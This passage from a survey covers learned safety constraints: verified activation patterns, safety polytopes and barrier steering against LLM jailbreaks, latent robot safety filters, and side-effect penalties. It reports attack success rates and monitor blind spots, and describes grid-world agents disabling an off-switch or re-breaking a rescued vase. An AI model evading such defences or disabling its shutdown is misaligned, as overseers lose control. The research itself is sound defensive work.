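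These regions are tiny. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) compared pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the most similar pictures of the same digit differed by much more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, so a proof about one person's handwritten 1 doesn't extend to another person's.

Describing a better region by hand is hard, because a formula that covered every arrangement of pixels forming a 1 would already solve digit recognition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the gap between formal specifications and realistic conditions a crucial open challenge. Geng and colleagues used the network's own neurons to define the region instead.

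### Activation patterns

A *neural activation pattern* marks each neuron as on, off or free. A neuron is active for a picture if its output is above zero. To find a pattern for the digit 1, a program runs all the training pictures labelled 1 through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. Given a threshold δ (delta), it marks a neuron "on" if the neuron is active for at least a fraction δ of the pictures, "off" if it is active for at most 1 − δ, and "free" otherwise.

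This invented example has four neurons and a δ of 0.9. The network classifies the input correctly if the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs is positive.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that activate it | 100% | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| Weight in the sum | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mined pattern | On | Off | Free | On |
| Pattern after shrinking | On | Off | Free | Free |

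In the mined pattern, neuron 2 contributes nothing, neurons 1 and 4 contribute positive amounts, and neuron 3's contribution is never negative. The sum is therefore positive, so every input that fits the pattern gets the right class. This proof doesn't depend on what any neuron responds to.

With a δ of 1, only neuron 1 would stay fixed. Neuron 2 could then make the sum negative, and the proof would fail. A looser pattern covers more inputs but makes the proof harder.

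The opposite problem is a pattern that fixes more neurons than the proof needs. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm called Coarsen that shrinks such patterns by freeing one neuron at a time and keeping the change if the proof still works. In the example, Coarsen can free neuron 4 because neuron 1 alone keeps the sum positive. The pattern then also covers pictures that leave neuron 4 off. Coarsen can't then free neuron 1 as well, because all four neurons might be off and the sum would be zero. If it had freed neuron 1 first, it would have had to keep neuron 4, so the result depends on the order in which it tries the neurons.

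Real networks have several layers, so a program called a solver has to do the proof. Geng and colleagues used the solver Marabou in both studies. Once the solver has set each neuron to on or off, the network reduces to linear equations. Each neuron whose state is not already determined can double the number of cases to check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact answers are possible for networks of this kind, but researchers often use faster approximations. An approximate solver may fail to prove a property that is true.

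### How much of the test data the patterns cover

In the 2022 experiments, the main network had four layers of 256 neurons. With δ at 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved that the network classifies every possible picture that fits the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. The pattern fitted 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, or 84%. With δ at 1, the pattern fitted 99% of them, but the proof failed. Even for pictures in which each pixel differed by at most 0.2 from one particular picture of a 1, the solver could rule out only two of the nine wrong answers. Geng and colleagues also proved that, with δ at 0.99, no picture can fit the patterns for two different digits.

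Shrinking the patterns raised the coverage further. The table shows the 2024 results for the digit 0 on the same type of network.

| Rule | Neurons fixed | Calls to the solver | Test pictures of 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions around single pictures (0.2 per pixel) | – | – | 0% |
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
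| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |

StochCoarsen saves time by freeing random groups of neurons at once. OptAdvPrune starts from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. If an adversarial example differs from the pattern only at neuron 2, freeing neuron 2 would make the pattern match the example, so that neuron has to stay fixed.

The method also worked on a breast tumour classifier with four layers of 32 neurons each. For one of the two diagnoses, Geng and colleagues cut the pattern from 102 fixed neurons to 31, and its coverage of test cases rose from 81% to 95%.

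The size of the gain on MNIST is less certain. For the digit 1, the 2024 paper gives 70% coverage before shrinking, while the earlier paper gives 84% for what seems to be the same pattern. Coverage after shrinking is 98.6%, a clear gain from either starting point.

These proofs guarantee what the network outputs, not that the output matches the digit someone wrote. If a picture of random static fit the pattern for 1, the theorem would guarantee only that the network labels it a 1. Geng and colleagues show a test picture that MNIST labels as a 7 but that their verified pattern identifies as a 1. They treat it as an example of imperfect data, and they may be right, but the proof doesn't show which label is correct.

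### Larger networks, without the proofs

Proofs were harder for more complicated images. On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues could prove robustness only for images that fitted a pattern and lay close to a given test image. At the largest distance they tried, they succeeded for three of seven test images, and in each case ruled out only one wrong answer.

By 2024, Geng and colleagues had estimated patterns for VGG-19, a well-known image network, using the 8,192 neurons in its final layers. Existing solvers couldn't verify these patterns, so they made adversarial versions of pictures that the network had classified correctly. None of the altered pictures still fitted the pattern for its original class. This is useful for noticing that something has changed, but the test didn't cover whether the altered pictures fitted the pattern for their new class, which is what an attacker disguising one thing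 as another would want.

The group's next method dropped proofs. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, studied a language model with 66 million parameters that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each emotion, they looked for neurons whose outputs exceed some threshold on tweets with that label and stay below it on others. A program then combined these conditions into rules such as "neurons 12 and 40 are both above their thresholds, or neuron 7 is". Rules over the last layer classified 80.58% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself.

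The researchers connected the rules to words only afterwards, by hiding words in a tweet and checking whether a rule stopped firing. The main rule for sadness depended on "sad", "lost" and "depression". A classifier based on such words had an F1 score of 0.499 for sadness, where 1 is perfect. That is a poor score, though better than the 0.297 of an existing dictionary of emotional words. F1 and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but translating the neuron rules into keywords seems to have lost much of what made them accurate.

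### The safety polytope

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learned a boundary for much larger language models from responses labelled safe or unsafe. They first pass an activation h through a "concept encoder", which turns it into a list f of 16,384 feature strengths. The encoder resembles the first half of an SAE and has a similar penalty to keep the features sparse, but it has no decoder and learns from the safety labels instead of by reconstructing activations.

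An activation counts as safe if its features satisfy

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

Here φₖ (phi) is a direction and ξₖ (xi) is a threshold, and training sets both. Each inequality allows a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region where all the inequalities hold is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides called facets. This invented example has two features and two facets. Facet 1 has direction (1, 0), facet 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8), and both thresholds are 2.

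| Response | Features | Facet 1 | Facet 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | Safe |
| B | (2.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.9 | Unsafe, facet 1 |
| C | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.2 | Unsafe, facet 2 |

A safe response has to satisfy every facet, but an unsafe one needs to violate only one. The training loss reflects this:

- for a safe response, the sum over all facets of max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ)
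- for an unsafe response, max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z), where z is the single facet assigned to it

A response adds to the loss unless it is on the correct side by at least the margin κ (kappa). If κ is 0.5 and the labels agree with the table, A adds nothing because it is at least 0.5 below both thresholds. B adds nothing because it exceeds the threshold of facet 1 by 0.5. C exceeds the threshold of facet 2 by only 0.2, so it adds 0.3, and training adjusts the facet or the encoder to exclude C more clearly. Two further terms penalise strong features and large facet directions.

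The labels are coarse. In the experiments on attacks, Chen and colleagues labelled the activation at every token in an unsafe response as unsafe, even where the token itself was harmless.

The polytope can also change what the model writes. At each token, if the activation is outside the polytope, the method looks for the closest activation h′ inside it:

minimise ‖h − h′‖₁ subject to φₖ · f(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every k

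The distance ‖h − h′‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the entries. If we ignore the encoder and edit the features directly, C moves from (1, 2) to (1, 1.75), which is the smallest change that brings facet 2 down to its threshold. In practice, a program takes 100 small steps towards a solution, so the edited activation may not end up fully inside the region. The model then continues from the edited activation.

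### Attacks stopped and abilities lost

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three models against nine attacks, which are ways of rewording or otherwise altering a harmful request so that the model complies. They trained each model's polytope on examples of the three attacks that worked best against that model, excluding Adaptive Attack, which they used only for testing.

| Model | Average attack success, before | After | Adaptive Attack, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
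|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 60% | 2% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 100% | 14% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

After steering on Qwen2, eight of the nine attacks each succeeded less than 2% of the time, but Adaptive Attack still succeeded every time. An attacker can choose the method that works, so Adaptive Attack's 100% success rate matters more than the average across all nine.

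The polytope must have flagged many harmless exam questions, even though steering left the exam scores unchanged. When Chen and colleagues made Ministral say "Sorry" whenever an activation left the polytope, its MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Steering preserved the score because its edits were usually too small to change the answer. The same false alarms would be a serious problem for a rule that halts the model or calls a person.

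Steering also made Ministral's output incoherent under many attacks, and some of the attacks may have failed for that reason. In a separate test of conversation, Qwen2's score fell from 6.03 to 5.49 out of 10, though the other two models' scores rose.

A more accurate detector can be worse for steering. On Llama 2, an ordinary neural network classified activations with 97% accuracy, compared with 91% for the polytope. But one of the strongest attacks still succeeded 27% of the time with steering based on the network, and only 0.4% of the time with steering based on the polytope.

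### What the facets responded to

Chen and colleagues trained a polytope with 50 facets on the safe and unsafe labels in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, such as violence and financial crime. They did not use the categories in training. Afterwards, they measured how much each facet's activity reveals about each category.

Without the concept encoder, many facets responded to several categories. Facet 36, for example, was strongly associated with eight of the 14. With the encoder, facets were more often strongly associated with only one category. The researchers also hid words in texts about child abuse and recorded which facets reacted. Facet 7 was sensitive to kidnapping, facet 22 mainly to sexual content, and facet 26 mainly to bullying.

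This suggests that facets can specialise in recognisable kinds of harm even if nobody tells them apart during training. Part of the specialisation comes from the training procedure, though, which deliberately spreads unsafe examples over different facets so that a few don't handle them all. The association scores are also scaled so that the highest in each category is 1, which means a score of 0.93 can still reflect a weak association. Many facets hardly ever responded to anything in the training data.

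Using multiple facets improved detection only slightly. On all the BeaverTails categories combined, a single facet classified Llama 2's activations with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the full polytope. Additional facets helped much more with steering, where using 20 reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 almost to zero.

### Curved boundaries and cones

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat facets with curved boundaries. A small neural network b gives each activation a number, which should be positive if the activation is safe and negative if it isn't. The method uses a control barrier function, a tool from control theory, to limit how fast b can fall. If b is 1 and may fall by at most half its value per step, it must be at least 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two, so it never drops below zero.

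A formula gives the necessary edit directly, which makes steering 58 to 79 times faster than the polytope's search. An operator can also combine boundaries learned from separate datasets, whereas adding a constraint to the polytope may require retraining. Tran and colleagues report far fewer successful attacks on four families of models. They state that their guarantee depends on the learned boundary capturing the intended safety property. The method guarantees that b stays positive, but whether a positive b corresponds to safe text depends on the labels.

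In a July 2026 successor, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues use SAEs again. They train an SAE on the model's activations, group the unsafe activations into clusters, and place one facet at each cluster. They learn a separate rule for each BeaverTails category. On Qwen3.5-9B, two facets were enough for 12 of the 14 categories, and accuracy was 95–99%. On the older Qwen2 1.5B, each category had needed 5 to 25 facets, which started in random directions.

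The SAE makes the rules much simpler, but it isn't clear how much it improves accuracy. On Qwen2, two facets with the SAE recognised child abuse with 83% accuracy, while five random facets reached 93%. Much of the improvement over earlier results may come from a better language model, since Uehara and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between models than between layers of one model.

They also tried cones instead of flat facets. An activation is unsafe if it lies within a certain angle of the cone's axis, measured from the cone's tip. At 90 degrees, the cone is a half-space. When one set of rules covered all the categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and flat facets 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in how the two versions scale their directions, so the shape may matter little.

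High accuracy on BeaverTails did not lead to much extra protection in their one practical comparison, which used flat facets on Qwen2. Without added defence, the model blocked 82.4% of harmful prompts and allowed 96.5% of helpful ones. With the facets, it blocked 84.1% and allowed only 89.3%. They did not test the cones against deliberate attacks or measure their effect on a model's abilities.

### A proof compared with an error rate

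Every input that fits a proved activation pattern gets the stated output, as long as the solver is correct and the network's weights haven't changed. The polytope and its successors have only a measured error rate, which applies to text similar to the test data, and attackers look for text that differs from it.

Even without attackers, a detector needs a very low error rate if harm is rare. Uehara and colleagues' cones wrongly flagged 3.8% of safe responses and missed 5.7% of unsafe ones, averaged over the 14 categories. If 100 of every 100,000 responses were harmful, a detector with these error rates would catch about 94 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms.

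To get proofs for language models, researchers need an exact statement of what to prove as well as faster solvers. For a digit classifier, "the network's score for 1 is higher than its score for every other digit" is exact, because the network has one output for each digit. Nobody has a formula that determines whether a paragraph is harmful. Researchers could use a second network as the definition of harm and prove that the first never produces text that the second would flag. But the proof would rule out harmful text only to the extent that the second network recognized it, and that network would have learned from labels.

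In both methods, people label outcomes and nobody has to name a feature. Because the rules depend on those labels, neither a proof nor a low error rate can reveal a consistent labeling mistake, like the one viewers made with the hidden thefts from the diamond vault. If someone swapped the labels for 1 and 7 throughout MNIST before training, the researchers could mine a pattern from pictures of 1s and prove that the network classifies every input that fits the pattern as a 7.

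## Robots and game agents constrained by learned features

Most of the rules described so far, including the safety polytope, are applied to one activation at a time. That is not enough for a robot, because once its camera shows a spill, it is too late to prevent it. Researchers have therefore combined learned rules with predictions of each action's outcome. Rules are also easier to test on robots and games, because anyone can count the sweets on a table, whereas people may disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful.

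### A filter that looks ahead

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and a robot. It passes on the controller's safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. Engineers usually write the safety condition over measured quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, but nobody has a formula for "about to spill a soft bag". In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned such conditions from camera images.

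Their filter relies on a *world model*. An encoder compresses the current images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and another network predicts the next latent state for any action. The world model learns from recordings of the robot and needs no safety labels. Its latent state resembles an activation in a language model, except that nobody extracts a dictionary from it and none of its entries has a name.

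People then mark recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failures a negative score and everything else a positive one. The remaining step, *reachability analysis*, finds the states from which failure has become unavoidable. It gives each latent state z a value:

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), the highest V that any action can reach next)

The value of a state is the lowest score on the best path that starts there. In an invented example, a robot holding a bag of sweets can lower it or pull it up.

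| State | Score ℓ | After lowering | After pulling | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag on table | 1.0 | Bag on table | Bag tilted | 1.0 |
| Bag tilted | 0.6 | Bag on table | Sweets sliding | 0.6 |
| Sweets sliding | 0.4 | Sweets spilled | Sweets spilled | −1.0 |
| Sweets spilled | −1.0 | Sweets spilled | Sweets spilled | −1.0 |

When the sweets are sliding, the classifier's score is still positive because nothing has spilled yet, but the value is −1 because both actions lead to a spill. If the bag is tilted and the controller chooses to pull, the filter uses the world model to predict the result, finds a value of −1, and lowers the bag instead.

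Real latent states are too large for such a table. The latent state in the Skittles experiment below had 98,304 entries. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a network to approximate V by trial and error inside the world model's predictions, so training the filter didn't require the robot to cause any more spills.

### Blocks, sweets and failure rates

The first test was a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. The image-based filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting points where a collision was still avoidable. A filter that received the car's true position and heading kept it safe from 246, so the latent state had retained nearly all the information needed to avoid the obstacle.

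In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. An existing method that estimates the risk of each action reduced toppling to 22%, but only at a setting that left 70% of the attempts unfinished. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't react until step 28, when they had fallen.

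Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 sequences, including 150 deliberate spills, and labelled the images by hand. They wanted a controller that often failed, so they trained one on demonstrations with a bag sealed on the inside, and it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time. Three of the four spills with the filter involved a single Skittle. The filter did not change the performance of a good controller.

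The same filter worked on green and purple Skittles bags and on a table with a black cloth, none of which had appeared in training. It failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the M&Ms bags as similar objects, but the world model couldn't predict how they would move. If so, a rule that depends on what happens next needs accurate predictions as well as recognition of the situation.

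### When the predictions are wrong

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in every state that required a right turn. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show the opposite error. Their recordings never included a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the world model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter did not intervene.

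Their solution is to treat unreliable predictions as a second kind of failure. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network itself predicts. The filter then uses the lower of the classifier's score and a second score, which is negative when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the classifier gives 0.7, the disagreement is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the second score is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the state counts as a failure. Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that the disagreement exceeds it on only a small share of familiar recordings kept out of training.

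In the simulation used to test the filter, a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Each rate comes from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Successful recordings only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Labelled failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter in the third row was built without examples of failure. Its trusted set was the successful recordings, and it treated anything unfamiliar as dangerous. It did about as well as the filter with labelled failures. A filter that combined both sources of information reduced failures further, but it intervened much more often and left more attempts unfinished. On a real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of movements that had knocked the tower down, and fewer replays ended in collapse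 with the combined filter than with the older one.

Disagreement between networks is still only a rough guide to error, because networks trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be inaccurate even in familiar situations. Their statistical guarantee covers how often the filter wrongly flags a familiar movement as unfamiliar, not how often the robot fails.

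### A picture as the rule

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the rule by supplying a picture, whereas a classifier fixes the rule before the robot starts work. The robot sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, and the picture shows chocolates in a place where they must not go. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the filter counts a new state as a failure if its cosine similarity to that latent state exceeds a threshold. During training, any recorded image could serve as the forbidden picture, so a new picture doesn't require a new filter.

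This comes close to a rule based only on a reference example, but measuring similarity between the raw latent states worked badly. In the car simulation, a filter that used this measure classified 48% of the unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues then added a *projector*, a small network that learned to give two images a high similarity when the car was in nearly the same place in both. The error fell to 8%.

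To train the projector, the researchers needed the car's true position in each image. For the sweeping robot, they used 300 recordings labelled with the objects' positions. The user supplies one picture, but many earlier labels determine which differences between pictures matter. The same problem arose in Arbital's poisoned burrito example.

The projector can also remove useful information. When the filter used only the projector's output, it kept the car safe for 50% of the starting points instead of 92%. The output described the car's position but not its heading, which the filter needs to steer away from an obstacle. The best version used the projector to judge similarity and the full latent state to choose actions.

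Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit a rule's error rate. Suppose people have labelled 99 pairs of images as showing the same failure, and the operator accepts a 10% chance of missing a new pair. The method gives a threshold that at least 90 of the 99 pairs meet. If a new pair comes from the same source as the others, it has at least a 90% chance of meeting that threshold.

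In the car simulation, the researchers calibrated the filter with pairs of positions less than 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres apart. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. People could therefore choose a safe distance in metres without knowing what any entry of the latent state meant.

On the real table, Agrawal and colleagues compared their filter with three ordinary filters, each built for one fixed forbidden area. When the user's picture showed a place between two of these areas, only the new filter detected the danger. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles images from the world model's training, so a user who wanted to forbid something the robot had never encountered would still need new recordings.

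### Dangers that the encoder discards

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed on a real robot that a safety filter can fail when the latent state barely distinguishes safe situations from unsafe ones. The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera never failed.

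Both filters used labels from the infrared camera, so the labels didn't cause the problem. An ordinary image doesn't show temperature well, which was partly obscured in the standard accuracy score. A classifier that used the ordinary camera's latent state was right 87% of the time, but most cases were safe, so it could score well by usually answering "safe". The images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, by a measure that corrects for this imbalance.

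In another task, camera images could show a failure but weren't enough to predict it. The robot tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. When the bottle was full, the camera-only world model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. After Kim and colleagues added a touch sensor, this happened only once in a separate set of trials. They also found that using extra sensors during training can improve a robot that later has only a camera, although the resulting filter is more cautious.

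Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove how bad such a gap can become. Suppose a quantity x doubles every minute, and a system's true safety is 1 − x, with negative values meaning it is unsafe. The encoder discards x, so the latent state is the same whether x starts at 0 or at 0.01. If x starts at 0, it stays there and the system is always safe, but if it starts at 0.01, the system becomes unsafe within seven minutes and keeps getting worse.

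The world model's predictions are also perfect in both cases, because x never affects the part of the world that the model describes. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish the two cases. This includes the disagreement test that Seo and colleagues use, because its networks receive the same inputs in both.

A hidden quantity does less damage if it shrinks by itself or has only a limited effect on safety. The operator can then add a margin equal to the largest drop in safety between situations that share a latent state. If the filter's score is correct for one of those situations and the others are at most 0.3 less safe, a score of 0.5 guarantees a true safety of at least 0.2. Calculating this margin requires knowing the true state, which operators of real systems often don't know.

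### How cautious must a filter be?

A filter can compensate for missing information by refusing more actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions such a filter refuses in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar combinations of latent state and action into cells and label each recorded action as safe or hazardous. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazardous action.

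| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | A filter that allows no recorded hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | Allows the cell |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | Refuses the cell |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | Refuses the cell |

In this invented example, 40 of the 100 safe actions are in the overlap. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least those 40 to block every recorded hazard.

In the experiment, a simulated ball rolls through a maze to a goal. One block sits in a random place, and only the camera images show where it is. Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders: a world model's own encoder, the same encoder with safety labels added to its training, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each encoder's filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

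| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended with it hitting a wall or the block. The separate encoder's filter cut these collisions to about 7% of runs.

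The world model's encoder received images of the block but discarded that information, because it was trained to predict the next latent state and could do so without it. The researchers checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the world model's encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the filter that used the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

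All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the one with the world model's encoder accepted 15% of those that involved the block. An operator who checked only the overall rate would have missed this weakness and thought the filter as safe as the others.

These results come from one maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the first two encoders only once. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with half as many divisions of the latent state and 37% with twice as many, so the overlap is useful mainly for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell, so the first filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%.

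Still, the comparison shows a difficulty for any rule over learned features. Features learned without labels may leave out the danger, and training on safety labels may fix this only for the dangers that people labelled. The separate encoder represents walls and blocks because its labels recorded collisions. If the operator later wanted to keep the ball off a wet patch of floor, the encoder might already have discarded information about the patch.

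### A penalty for changing what is possible

A different approach avoids describing the danger at all. People can usually say what task they want done, but they can't list everything the agent should leave alone. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, even goals that nobody cares about. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the method with this formula:

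Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Each of the n auxiliary goals has its own reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could get for goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all n goals, then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the result. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

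Suppose a robot can reach its destination faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck. This invented example has three auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67.

| | Do nothing | Push the crate | Walk around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of goal 1 | 10 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Value of goal 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Value of goal 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 |
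| Penalty divided by 20 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Reward after penalty | 0 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Pushing the crate gives a higher ordinary reward, but the penalty makes walking around it the better choice. None of the three goals needs to mention crates, because a stuck crate blocks part of the room and so affects many things the robot might otherwise do.

The formula penalises increases as well as decreases. If people are about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch would greatly increase the robot's ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for decreases alone would allow it. Because the formula uses the absolute size of each change, disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

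The 2019 experiments used five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid, such as wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. Each auxiliary goal assigned random numbers to the states. The full method avoided all five side effects, while an earlier method that penalised the agent for losing access to states avoided three. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to avoid the side effect. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

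A simpler version without a model of the future failed the off-switch test. The switch would take effect after two steps unless the agent disabled it. If the agent did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so the value of every auxiliary goal stayed high, and disabling the switch immediately changed those values little. The full method predicted the result of doing nothing for several steps, which revealed the difference between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

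### One unnamed number in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which earn nothing but are easy to destroy. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed these patterns.

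A game agent was trained with a safety rule over one unnamed feature, which was learned without labels. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder learned to compress each view of the game into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then learned its real task, with a penalty for actions that changed how large the number could become. It was never told that green patterns in the game mattered.

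| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

One goal was enough to reduce side effects on all four tasks, which surprised the researchers. The size of the reduction is less certain. When they varied the settings on the easy task, the standard version had just over half the side effects of an agent without a penalty, rather than 28%. Their additional data suggest that results depend on which levels the game generates.

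Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern reduces what the agent can achieve for many different goals, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the loss. The mathematics supports part of this explanation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount rate used in SafeLife, the best achievable value of any goal is at most about 33. If an agent can move between two states in at most two steps in either direction, that value differs between them by at most about 2. A quickly reversible change therefore has little effect on the value, while an irreversible one can have a large effect. But this doesn't guarantee that a particular irreversible loss will change the value of a particular goal.

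Suppose the autoencoder's number mainly reflected how bright a room was. A cleaning robot could then shred a box of family letters with almost no penalty, because shredding them wouldn't change how bright it could make the room. In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, even though more goals should make such gaps less likely, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. Side effects also tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels. A single number may not be able to describe so many levels, though this is a guess.

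A latent filter needs labelled failures, trusted recordings or an example image, while the side-effect penalty needs a definition of doing nothing. Neither needs names for the learned features, and both can fail when the learned state leaves out what people care about. Even if the learned state includes the letters, the penalty protects them only if destroying them affects the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues note that the penalty may miss distant effects for this reason. A factory robot that polluted a river downstream, for example, might remain just as able to pursue its auxiliary goals.

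Simpler or stricter penalties have problems too. One alternative in the SafeLife experiments penalised every cell that differed from the start of the game. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects on two of the three tasks where little changed by itself, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. Under attainable utility preservation, an agent stopped moving when the penalty weight λ was large enough.

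### Compared with what?

"Doing nothing" can be defined in several ways, and the definition affects what the agent does. In the 2019 grid worlds, Turner and colleagues tried comparing the agent's options with those it had at the start. The agent then blocked a pallet on its way to a person, because letting it arrive would have changed the situation from how it started.

They also tried comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. With this comparison, an agent tested on rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. The version that passed all five tests used as its comparison, at each step, what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

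Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a weakness in that version. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent pays a penalty for opening the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, because doing nothing once the door is open also leads to a broken vase. They recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, which would give it a reason to close the door.

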